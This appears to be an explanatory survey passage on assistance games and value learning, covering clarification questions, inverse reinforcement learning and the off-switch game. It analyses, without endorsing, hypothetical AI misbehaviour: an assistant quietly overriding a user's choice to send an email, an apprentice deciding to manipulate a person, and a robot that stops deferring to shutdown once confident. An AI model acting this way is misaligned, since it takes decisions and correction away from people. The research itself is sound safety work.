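An assistant that waits for corrections needs to know how people correct things. "Apprenticeship Learning from Human Intent" compared eight simulated people with recordings of five real people building houses in 18 sessions. Simulated people trained to maximise reward predicted real actions poorly. They also built far too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for the real people.

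Simulated people trained by behaviour cloning predicted individual actions well but built houses too slowly, apparently because their small errors accumulated. After ten minutes, the best of them had finished 41% of the house, while real people had finished 80%. The most useful model combined cloning with planning. It finished 75% of the house in the same time and still predicted actions fairly well. The researchers used this model to train their final assistant.

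In simulation, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and saved the person about 66 actions out of 245. An assistant trained by imitation built only 2.9% and saved about four. It had first learned to predict a simulated person's actions across 10,000 building sessions, and then to copy an expert human helper.

Real people then built the same house five times each, first for practice and then alone and with each of three helpers, in random order. On a five-point scale, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and a human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and they were impressed by how well it learned from corrections.

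The imitation-trained assistant had only nine sessions with the expert to copy, so more recordings might have narrowed the gap. The researchers didn't compare their assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because it is hard to judge whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful. Still, the study shows that an assistant can learn a goal while working towards it, even when there are far too many goals to list. Mistakes were easy to undo in this setting, though, since anyone could remove a misplaced block.

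### Choosing questions with a language model

REVOIR, the method that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced in September 2026, is for assistants that can talk. Here the possible goals are descriptions in ordinary language. The assistant can't list them all, so it works with a few weighted guesses. When answering questions, it goes through four steps at each turn:

1. Guess the intent. A language model writes five interpretations of what the user might want.
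2. Weight the guesses. The model scores each one from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the scores are rescaled to add up to 1.
3. Test possible questions. The model writes five questions and simulates how a user with each intent would reply. After each reply, it updates the guesses, drafts an answer and rates it.
4. Compare. If the best question leads to a high enough average rating, after subtracting the cost of reading and replying, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it answers straight away.

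*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) illustrates ambiguity with the question "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in 1982, 1999 and 2014. If a model scores the three versions 8, 2 and 6, their weights are 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%, so an answer about the 1982 version would have an even chance of being the right one. The assistant could ask for the year, but a short answer naming all three actresses would also resolve the ambiguity, and the user wouldn't have to reply.

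The weights are only a language model's rough judgments. The researchers preferred them to the probabilities that the model assigns to pieces of text, because those can change with typos or sentence length. The penalty for a message depends on the user's word limit. Messages within the limit have no penalty. Beyond the limit, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the value of a perfect answer, at twice the limit.

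If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR also counts what it would learn from the correction toward the value of answering now. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the leading guess, which is 50% in the Annie example.

### Fewer questions, better results

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the conversation ended with the assistant's answer, REVOIR scored up to 0.553 using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and asked an average of 5.6 questions. A version that chose questions by information gain asked up to nine and never scored above 0.540. Answering immediately scored 0.495. These differences are small, but they cover a fair part of the available range, because even a model that was given the right answer and reworded it scored only 0.619. A majority vote over 20 samples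 from an ordinary reasoning prompt scored slightly higher than REVOIR, at 0.564, but used more computation.

When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR scored 0.56 to 0.57 with only two to four questions and corrections in total. The other methods all needed more questions and corrections than before. Only REVOIR relied on easy corrections instead of questions, as the rule recommends.

The second test, ADAPT, was a simulated household with more than 230 objects. The assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of new users, which is the fairer figure, and 59% for users whose profiles were already in its prompt. A model fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

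REVOIR also satisfied about six percentage points more of the preferences than an assistant that always asked questions. This gain came from the example user profiles in its prompt. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of the preferences, roughly the same as the assistant that always asked, but it chose its questions better and saved users effort by asking only an eleventh as many.

In this test, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started on the meal, while the other methods could ask as they worked. The researchers see this as a handicap. It also means the kitchen results are evidence for choosing questions by their value, but not for mixing questions with work.

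REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful together. Suppose an assistant has to book a flight and doesn't know which of two dates or which of two airports the user wants. Booking the right flight scores 10, booking a wrong one scores −20, and each question subtracts 1. After one answer, the assistant would still have only an even chance of booking the right flight, so it should not book. A single question therefore seems useless, although asking both would lead to a score of 10 − 2 = 8. Asking about the date and the airport in one message solves this case, but a longer chain of questions needs more planning.

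All the users in these tests were simulated. Human annotators who checked the simulated user in the first test agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The method still worked reasonably well when the simulated user was inattentive, but the researchers say it needs testing with real people.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested whether a model that reasons for longer works out for itself when to ask. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it responds. They used a common prompting method that lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting, with no explicit belief or costs.

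The model asked very few questions at any reasoning effort setting above "low", and the extra effort improved its answers only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers conclude that the models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer, not to consider whether they need more information. That fits the results, but counting questions doesn't show what the models were reasoning about.

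### How often do assistants ask?

In May 2026, Su and Cardie published a study of ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked directly whether they were ambiguous, but when asked to answer the same questions, they almost always did so without seeking clarification. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but for at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but made them ask for clarification even less often.

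The models in the study were old by the time it came out. The newest, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, date from April 2025. The others were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

The gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it may also be smaller than it looks. Many of the models called clear questions ambiguous too, so part of their apparent awareness was a habit of answering "ambiguous". The study also counts a reply that covers every interpretation as a direct answer, even though it may serve the user better than a question would. After a wrong answer about a film, the user usually just has to send one more message, so rarely asking about trivia could be sensible under the ask-or-act rule. A better test would be whether a model asks more when a mistake would be more serious,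 but Su and Cardie didn't vary how serious the mistakes were.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) examines requests that are incomplete because the person is wrong about the situation. In the paper's example, someone asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from the person's current account and overdraws it. The request seemed clear enough that an assistant checking only for ambiguous wording might not have asked for clarification.

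The experiment tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B on abstract planning problems with the same structure. Each model received some of the person's goals, the plan they expected the robot to follow, and descriptions of the actual situation and the situation as the person believed it to be. It had to name all the person's goals, including the hidden ones. None of the models asked a question without being told to.

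Qwen did best overall. In its best domain, it found 75% of the hidden goals but got the complete set right in only 52% of the problems. When the researchers told the models to ask questions and had another model answer as the person, performance improved greatly in some domains.

However, the first prompt told the models to name the goals in a single step, and nobody was there to answer a question, so the fact that they asked no questions is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real conversation. The Llama and Mistral models were nearly two years old. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are newer, but all four are fairly small models that anyone can download, and neither study tested the strongest assistants available in late 2026.

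Training plausibly explains why assistants don't ask more questions. *AssistanceZero* points out that RLHF usually rewards a single reply that people rate highly, which discourages a model from asking questions or hedging. Su and Cardie give a similar explanation. If raters prefer a confident guess to a question, a model learns to guess, even when a question would have led to a better answer one message later. Neither study tests this by changing how raters judge questions.

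### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. The new Spec is organised around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It treats instructions as usually the clearest evidence of what people want, but not a complete statement of it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on using other evidence, such as earlier conversations and memories, to understand what the user intends.

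This is close to the idea behind apprenticeship learning, but the Spec describes behaviour, not a method, and doesn't require a model to keep explicit probabilities or calculate the value of a question. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary of the Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model given an unclear request should cover the possible meanings if it can, check when the user might not endorse the request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed.

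The Spec warns against following instructions too literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". One of its examples is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure the user will regret sending it. If it applied the ask-or-act rule to that prediction, it might quietly leave the email unsent, since asking would take the user's time and probably wouldn't change the outcome. Under the Spec, the assistant can raise the concern and help the user think it over, but it mustn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. The ask-or-act rule has no such restriction unless the designer adds one, for example by penalizing actions that take the choice away from the user.

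Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. In a difficult case, a user might ask for the cheapest flight, which leaves at six in the morning, when their past bookings suggest that they hate early departures. Changing the flight later would cost £40. Whether the assistant should ask before booking depends on how likely the user is to mind the early departure, how much changing the flight would bother them and how much they dislike being asked.

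## Can behaviour reveal what a person wants?

An assistant that infers from past bookings that a user hates early flights could be wrong for several reasons. Perhaps no train reaches the airport before seven, and the user doesn't mind early flights but needs to take the train. Perhaps the user books in a hurry and makes mistakes that the assistant's model of people doesn't allow for. Even a complete record of everything the user would ever book might not show which bookings reflect what they want and which are mistakes.

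This need not matter to an apprentice that only has to match a demonstrator. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) is mainly about the other use of IRL, understanding what a person wants, which requires an inferred reward at least close to the true one.

### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions, including the earlier example of a reward that is zero everywhere. Doubling all the rewards or adding 5 to each doesn't change which policy is best, except that adding 5 can change it if the person can end the task early or prolong it.

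*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ into

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 100 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Entering the kitchen adds 90 to the reward, and leaving at the next time step subtracts 100, which is 90 after discounting, so the two cancel out. The changes also cancel out if the person stays longer, because each extra time step in the kitchen subtracts 10. Over a whole run, every policy's total changes by the same amount, −Φ of the starting state, so the policies' order stays the same.

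When outcomes are uncertain, there is another way to change their values without changing the person's behaviour. Suppose a commuter takes a tram worth 2 rather than a bus that is early half the time and late half the time. The choice makes sense if the bus is worth 1 either way, but also if an early bus is worth 101 and a late one −99, because the average is still 1. Behaviour also provides no evidence about the value of events that never happen, such as walking through a door that is always locked.

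Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how much ambiguity is left when the apprentice has unlimited data and a correct model of the person. If the person is noisily rational, the only remaining ambiguity comes from potential shaping and redistribution among outcomes. The same is true in the maximum-entropy model, where the person seeks reward plus a weighted bonus for keeping their choices varied. In both cases, the apprentice can rank every policy correctly in the environment where it learned.

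A perfectly rational person reveals less about what they want than someone who makes mistakes. By watching the rational person, the apprentice can learn which actions are best, but in almost any environment it can't tell how the other policies compare. How often someone mistakenly picks a worse option shows how much worse they think it is.

### When the ambiguity matters

The remaining ambiguity can do damage when the apprentice uses the reward somewhere else.

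| Change to the reward | Same environment | New transition probabilities | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Add a constant, in a task that never ends | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Potential shaping | Harmless | Harmless | Can mislead |
| Redistribute reward among outcomes | Harmless | Can mislead | Harmless |

Suppose a new timetable makes the bus early 51% of the time. If the bus is worth 1 whether or not it is early, the commuter should still take the tram. Under the other reward function, the bus is now worth 0.51 × 101 − 0.49 × 99 = 3, so an apprentice that had inferred this function would switch to the bus. If the two outcomes had been worth 10,001 and −9,999, the bus would now be worth 201.

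The kitchen reward has the same problem with the discount factor. If the apprentice plans with γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9, the bonus and the penalty no longer cancel, and each time step in the kitchen earns an extra 0.01 × 100 = 1. With Φ = 10,000, each step would earn an extra 100, and the apprentice might never leave.

Skalse and Abate measure such errors on a scale from 0 to 1, after removing the differences that don't affect how policies rank. At 0, two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and at 1 they are exact opposites. Suppose the new environment differs in its transition probabilities, even in a single state, or in its discount factor. Then for *any* behaviour the apprentice might have observed, some pairs of reward functions explain it equally well but are at, or arbitrarily close to, a distance of 1 in the new environment. (For a change of discount factor, this requires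 only that the person's actions make some difference to what happens next.)

This is a worst case, and it relies on enormous rewards that happen to cancel out in the original environment. An apprentice that ruled out such rewards would make only small errors after a small enough change. But the behaviour fits these rewards just as well, so the apprentice would be ruling them out because they seem implausible.

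### When the model of the person is wrong

So far the apprentice has known how the person's behaviour depends on their goal. Skalse and Abate write g for the real relationship and f for the one the apprentice assumes. A person with the true reward R* behaves as g(R*). Given unlimited data, the apprentice settles on a reward R_H that would lead to the same behaviour under its own model:

f(R_H) = g(R*).

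The assumed model is *robust* to the error if every R_H that satisfies this equation is close enough to R*. "Close enough" can mean that both rewards have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The definition also requires that f can also produce any behaviour g produces, and that the inferred reward would be close enough to the true one if f were correct.

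| The apprentice assumes the person is | It finds the right best policies despite an error if | It ranks all policies correctly despite an error if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never | Never |
| Noisily rational | In every state, the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only β, the person's reliability, is wrong |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple condition | Only α, the weight on variety, is wrong |

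An error in β only rescales the reward here, so the policies keep the same ranking. With limited data, a wrong β can still make the apprentice overconfident, as Brown and Niekum found.

Under noisy rationality, the apprentice can find the best policies however many mistakes a person makes, as long as the best action remains the most common one. But many human mistakes are habits, and a habitual mistake can be more common than the best action. Suppose someone wants to be asleep by eleven and manages it one night in seven. The apprentice will conclude that they prefer to stay up, and more nights of data will only make it more certain.

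### How far off can a small error lead?

Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct model of the person does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, and that this holds for all three standard models.

A noisily rational person with β = 1 who values tea 0.001 more than coffee will choose tea 50.025% of the time. If the apprentice estimates 49.975% instead, an error of 0.05 percentage points, it will infer the opposite preference. The proof covers any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, but it relies on rewards so small that the person hardly cares about anything, and the paper itself calls such rewards unlikely. A person who barely prefers tea also loses little by getting coffee.

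An error in the discount factor is more worrying. Suppose someone can have a snack now, worth 1, or a dinner in ten time steps, worth 2.5. If their discount factor is γ = 0.9, the dinner is worth only 2.5 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.87 now, so they take the snack. An apprentice that assumes γ = 0.95 infers that the dinner is worth less than 1/0.95¹⁰ ≈ 1.67. If it has to choose between one dinner and two snacks, all available immediately, it will pick the snacks, although the person would prefer the dinner.

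Here a more accurate γ would reduce the apprentice's mistake, but in the worst case the inferred reward can be about 0.5 or more away from the true one, an angle of 60 degrees, however small the error in γ. As the kitchen example shows, two people with the same γ can behave identically even though their rewards are nearly opposite when judged with a slightly different γ. The apprentice has to infer the same reward for both people, and no single reward can be close to both of theirs.

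A small error about the transition probabilities can do just as much damage. For instance, a driver might take a detour because they haven't heard that a bridge has reopened, and an apprentice that knows the bridge is open might conclude that they love the scenery.

The discount factor γ is also hard to get right. Researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and the behavioural studies that Skalse and Abate cite suggest that people discount *hyperbolically*, meaning that the same delay matters much less when the reward is already far off than when it is near. No single γ describes this. The theorems show what can go wrong, but not how often. The paper also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of people led to large errors that shrank as the models improved.

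### Is it a goal or a mistake?

A better model of people would therefore help, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it can't be learned from behaviour alone.

A person can be modelled by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and bad habits. The apprentice is assumed to know the person's policy π perfectly, including what they would do in situations that never come up. It has to find a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

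Any reward function R can be part of such a pair, because a planner p that outputs π whatever reward it receives satisfies p(R) = π. So observing the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function.

Three pairs are especially simple. The reward function R_π gives 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

- *An indifferent planner with zero reward.* The planner outputs π for every reward function, including the one that is zero everywhere, so the pair fits.
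- *A greedy planner with R_π.* The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Only the person's own action earns 1, so it picks that action in every state.
- *An anti-greedy planner with −R_π.* The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The person's own action earns −1 and the others 0, so again it picks that one.

Different explanations of what a person wants can predict the same behaviour. Suppose someone burns their toast every morning. We would probably say that they want it golden brown and aren't paying attention, but they might also have no preference, want burnt toast and be very good at making it, or hate burnt toast and always do what is worst for themselves.

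If several reward functions fit a person's behaviour, an apprentice that can't choose among them can't limit its losses much. Suppose policies can score between 0 and 100 under one of these functions, and the apprentice's policy scores 70. If that function is the true one, the apprentice loses 30. If its negative is the true one, scores run from −100 to 0, the policy scores −70, and the apprentice loses 70. Whatever the policy scores, the two losses add up to 100, so one of them is at least 50. Since both functions fit the behaviour, the apprentice can't rule out losing at least half as much as the worst possible policy would.

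### Why not prefer the simplest explanation?

Scientists also face endless explanations that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits produces the policy when the planner runs on the reward. A program for the pair therefore needs only a little extra code to become a program for the policy.
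2. A little extra code also turns a program for the policy into any of the three pairs above.
3. So none of the three is much longer than the shortest pair that fits.

If the shortest pair took a million bits, for example, the indifferent planner with zero reward might take a million and a few hundred.

The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from each of their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already contains the resulting choices, but not the judgement that they are mistakes. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples.

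Even if the realistic pair of planner and reward were the shortest, its opposite would be only slightly longer. Reversing the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds two minus signs and produces the same behaviour. A preference for simplicity therefore gives little reason to favour what someone wants over the exact opposite.

The designer could avoid this problem by picking a programming language in which the realistic pair is short, but would need to know the right answer first. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others.

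### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano makes a related argument in his essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He removes the practical difficulties by giving the apprentice unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The apprentice only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants, but Christiano considers even this easy version unsolved.

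A more accurate model of a person also reproduces their mistakes more accurately. Suppose a driver tailgates when running late, and the apprentice can predict exactly when. If the apprentice takes over the driving, it still has to decide whether to tailgate. The driver may accept the risk to save time, or may underestimate the risk and would not accept it if they knew how large it was. To drive better than this person by their own standards, the apprentice needs a model of human error that identifies which parts of the behaviour not to copy.

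More data can't supply that model of error, because both explanations predict the same driving. In most of machine learning, a designer can compare two models by testing their predictions, but these two differ only in which actions they classify as mistakes. Noisy rationality is a model of error in which mistakes are random and serious ones are rare. It works well for a taxi driver's choice of route, but much less well for somebody who gambles away their rent every month.

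Christiano's argument doesn't show that the problem is impossible. It shows that the model of error has to contain something that behaviour doesn't provide.

### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest directly supplying *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

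In the toast example, suppose the designer adds the assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the person who wants nothing and the one who always does the worst thing for themselves, but not the person who likes burnt toast. To rule out that person too, the designer might add the assumption that swearing at the toaster is a sign of disappointment.

The apprentice can't check such assumptions against behaviour, and people disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

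Examining a person's reasoning could help reveal what they want. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call, which means matching his bet. She may want his money and have called because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have called because his confidence convinced her that he had the better hand. The action is the same, but a program representing her reasoning would depend on her cards in the first case and on Bob's behaviour in the second. This only works if the observer knows what each part of the program represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

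Wrong assumptions are more dangerous if the apprentice can influence the person. Suppose the apprentice is 99% sure that manipulating someone wouldn't change what they really want, but assigns a 1% chance to whatever they pursue afterwards being their true goal. Leaving them alone scores 50 either way. Manipulating them into pursuing something trivially easy scores 100 if the unlikely assumption is true and, say, 49.9 if it isn't. The average is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 49.9 ≈ 50.4, so an apprentice that maximises its expected score would manipulate them.

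### Watching the person in several environments

Observing a person in more varied environments does reduce reward ambiguity. If a commuter still takes the tram after the new timetable comes in, that rules out the reward function that makes the bus worth 3. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao and colleagues showing that fewer reward functions can fit behaviour from several environments than from one. If a person acts optimally in enough different environments, only the scale of the reward and an added constant remain unknown, and neither affects which actions are best.

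Observing a person in more environments doesn't separate their goals from their mistakes, however. Somebody who burns toast in every kitchen might be careless or might like burnt toast. The indifferent planner is a list of what they do in each kitchen. Armstrong and Mindermann's result already assumes that the apprentice knows the whole policy, so further environments add nothing.

Observing a person in different settings can reveal that their choices are inconsistent. Someone might choose a healthy lunch when ordering in the morning but a burger when ordering at noon. An apprentice that observes both choices can rule out any simple reward for food as the explanation, but it still needs an assumption to decide which choice reflects what the person wants.

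### Aiming for narrow goals

Christiano also distinguishes *ambitious* from *narrow* value learning. An ambitious apprentice tries to learn what a person wants overall, well enough to pursue it independently over the long term. A narrow one learns the smaller goals the person has at the moment, such as filing a tax return or keeping the hallway clear.

For narrow goals, a crude model of human error is often good enough. People are usually competent at everyday tasks, so noisy rationality describes them fairly accurately, and they can see the result and correct it. Most successful experiments with apprentices have had narrow goals, such as driving in a simulator or building a house in Minecraft.

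The impossibility result still applies, but the missing assumption is much easier to supply. If someone forgets to claim the same tax deduction every year, an apprentice has to assume that they would rather pay less tax, and hardly anyone would object. It is less clear what to assume about a person who works every weekend, because that depends on how they want to live. Narrow learning leaves such questions to the person. That is sensible for an assistant, but it doesn't help a system that has to make long-term decisions for someone who can't judge them.

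### Keeping every goal that fits

Instead of choosing one reward, an apprentice can keep all those that are consistent with the evidence. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators. For each one, the designer declares a limit ε on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The apprentice keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit:

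best possible value under r − demonstrator's value under r ≤ ε.

Each new demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If the demonstrators together cover enough of the task, the set comes close to the set of rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal, even if none of them performs well overall.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy seemed to fall short under the inferred reward, so 0 would be ideal. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method treated the demonstrators' common mistakes as preferences.

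A test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one arithmetic tool and made errors with the other four. The model trained with the new method preferred the correct answer over an answer with at most one error 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator, and 75% after learning from all five. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from a model with no preference.

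This is real progress on learning from people who make different mistakes, but the limit ε is an assumption about human error. Suppose golden toast is worth 1 and burnt toast 0. If the designer declares that the person who burns their toast loses at most 0.1, the apprentice discards this reward, because under it burning the toast loses them 1. If the designer allows a loss of 1, the apprentice keeps this reward, along with one that favours burnt toast. The declared limit therefore determines which rewards the apprentice keeps, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the true limits may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while monitoring performance, which requires some other way to judge performance.

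The set also contains useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. To exclude these, the method picks the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a policy that the designer believes is much worse. This belief is another normative assumption, though usually a safe one.

### When the person is still learning

People may also make poor choices because they haven't yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before realising that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats the early choices as preferences will be wrong about what that person likes.

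In this model, the person chooses repeatedly and experiences the reward each time, while the apprentice sees only the choices. The person is a *no-regret* learner if their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. With such a person, the apprentice can do nearly as well by assuming that the person's latest choice is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the apprentice's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's.

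In general, the apprentice can't learn anything else from behaviour. Suppose a person watches a thriller every night. They have no regret whether they like only thrillers or like all films equally. The apprentice sees the same choices in both cases, so in at least one of them its estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference between the two rewards. Observing the person for longer doesn't help. If thrillers became unavailable, the apprentice would have no basis for suggesting another film.

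The apprentice can learn more if the person chooses with noisy rationality while their estimates of the rewards approach the truth. It counts how often the person makes each choice and uses the formula in reverse to infer the differences in reward. Suppose the person has picked thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10% over many nights. With β = 1, thrillers are worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more than comedies and ln(60/10) ≈ 1.79 more than documentaries. The person's early experiments distort these figures, but their influence fades. If the person learns at a typical rate, the apprentice's average error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of choices.

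These results are purely theoretical, and similar guarantees for predicting the person's final behaviour are still conjectures. The apprentice also has to know β and assume that the person's mistakes eventually disappear, apart from random noise. That assumption suits someone exploring films better than someone who has made the same cooking mistake for 30 years. The true reward is also fixed in this model, so it covers people who are discovering what they like, but not people whose tastes change.

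## Does uncertainty about the goal make an apprentice safer?

An apprentice can settle on the wrong goal even with unlimited data, because its model of the person may be wrong. When that happens, someone has to be able to stop it. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That only works if the machine doesn't prevent it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls such a machine *corrigible*, a term from Soares and colleagues for a system that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention".

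A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, even without a survival instinct, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Russell proposes building a robot that pursues whatever the person wants but is uncertain about what that is. If the person reaches for the off switch, the robot should treat this as evidence that its plan is bad for them. Since it aims to do what is good for them, it has a reason to let them switch it off.

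### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this argument into mathematics, with Russell as one of the co-authors. A robot is considering an action worth U to the person, and it has a belief about U but doesn't know it. It has three options:

- Act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. On average this is worth E[U].
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
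- Tell the person what it plans to do and wait. The person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A faultless person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the better of the other two options. Waiting is worth strictly more than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative (Theorem 1). This is the same reasoning as in the ask-or-act rule, with the person's decision as a free and perfectly reliable answer.

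Suppose a household robot plans to clear out the garage. With probability 0.6 the owner will be pleased, which is worth +10. Otherwise the robot will throw away something irreplaceable, which is worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a faultless owner is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is 6, the gap between waiting and its next best option.

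The robot has an incentive to wait only because the owner's decision is linked to the value of the action. Suppose a faulty fuse, instead of the owner, cuts the power 40% of the time, whatever the robot is planning. The fuse stops the robot as often as the owner would, but waiting is now worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that models people as part of its surroundings, like the fuse or a lightning strike, never has a positive reason to wait for them.

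### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision one time in five, whether the action is good or bad. At 60% confidence, waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2.

This is less than 6 but still better than acting or switching off. The result depends on how sure the robot is:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a faultless owner | Wait for an owner who errs one time in five |
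|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −14 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

At 95% confidence, the robot expects to lose more from the owner wrongly stopping a good action (0.95 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.9) than it gains from the owner stopping a bad one (0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8), so it no longer has an incentive to wait. With this owner, the robot waits if its confidence is between about 33% and 89%. Below that range it switches itself off, and above that range it acts without asking.

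A noisily rational owner would make the more serious mistake less often. Under the noisy-rationality formula, an owner who wrongly stops a good clear-out 20% of the time would wrongly allow a bad one only about 6% of the time. This raises the upper limit only slightly, from 89% to just over 90%, because at high confidence most of the loss comes from good actions that the owner stops.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a noisily rational person when the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

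incentive to wait = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction).

The slope is how much more likely the person becomes to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess, and the second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. Waiting is better when the robot is very uncertain (large σ²) and the person's decisions depend strongly on the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) considers both the bell curve and this model of human error unrealistic. It solves the game for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

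### Deference fades as the robot learns

An apprentice is meant to learn what the person wants, so its uncertainty should shrink. Suppose the garage robot sees the owner do something that is three times as likely if they want the garage cleared as if they don't. Its confidence that they want it cleared rises from 60% to 82%. A second such observation raises it to 93%, and the robot no longer has a reason to wait for this owner.

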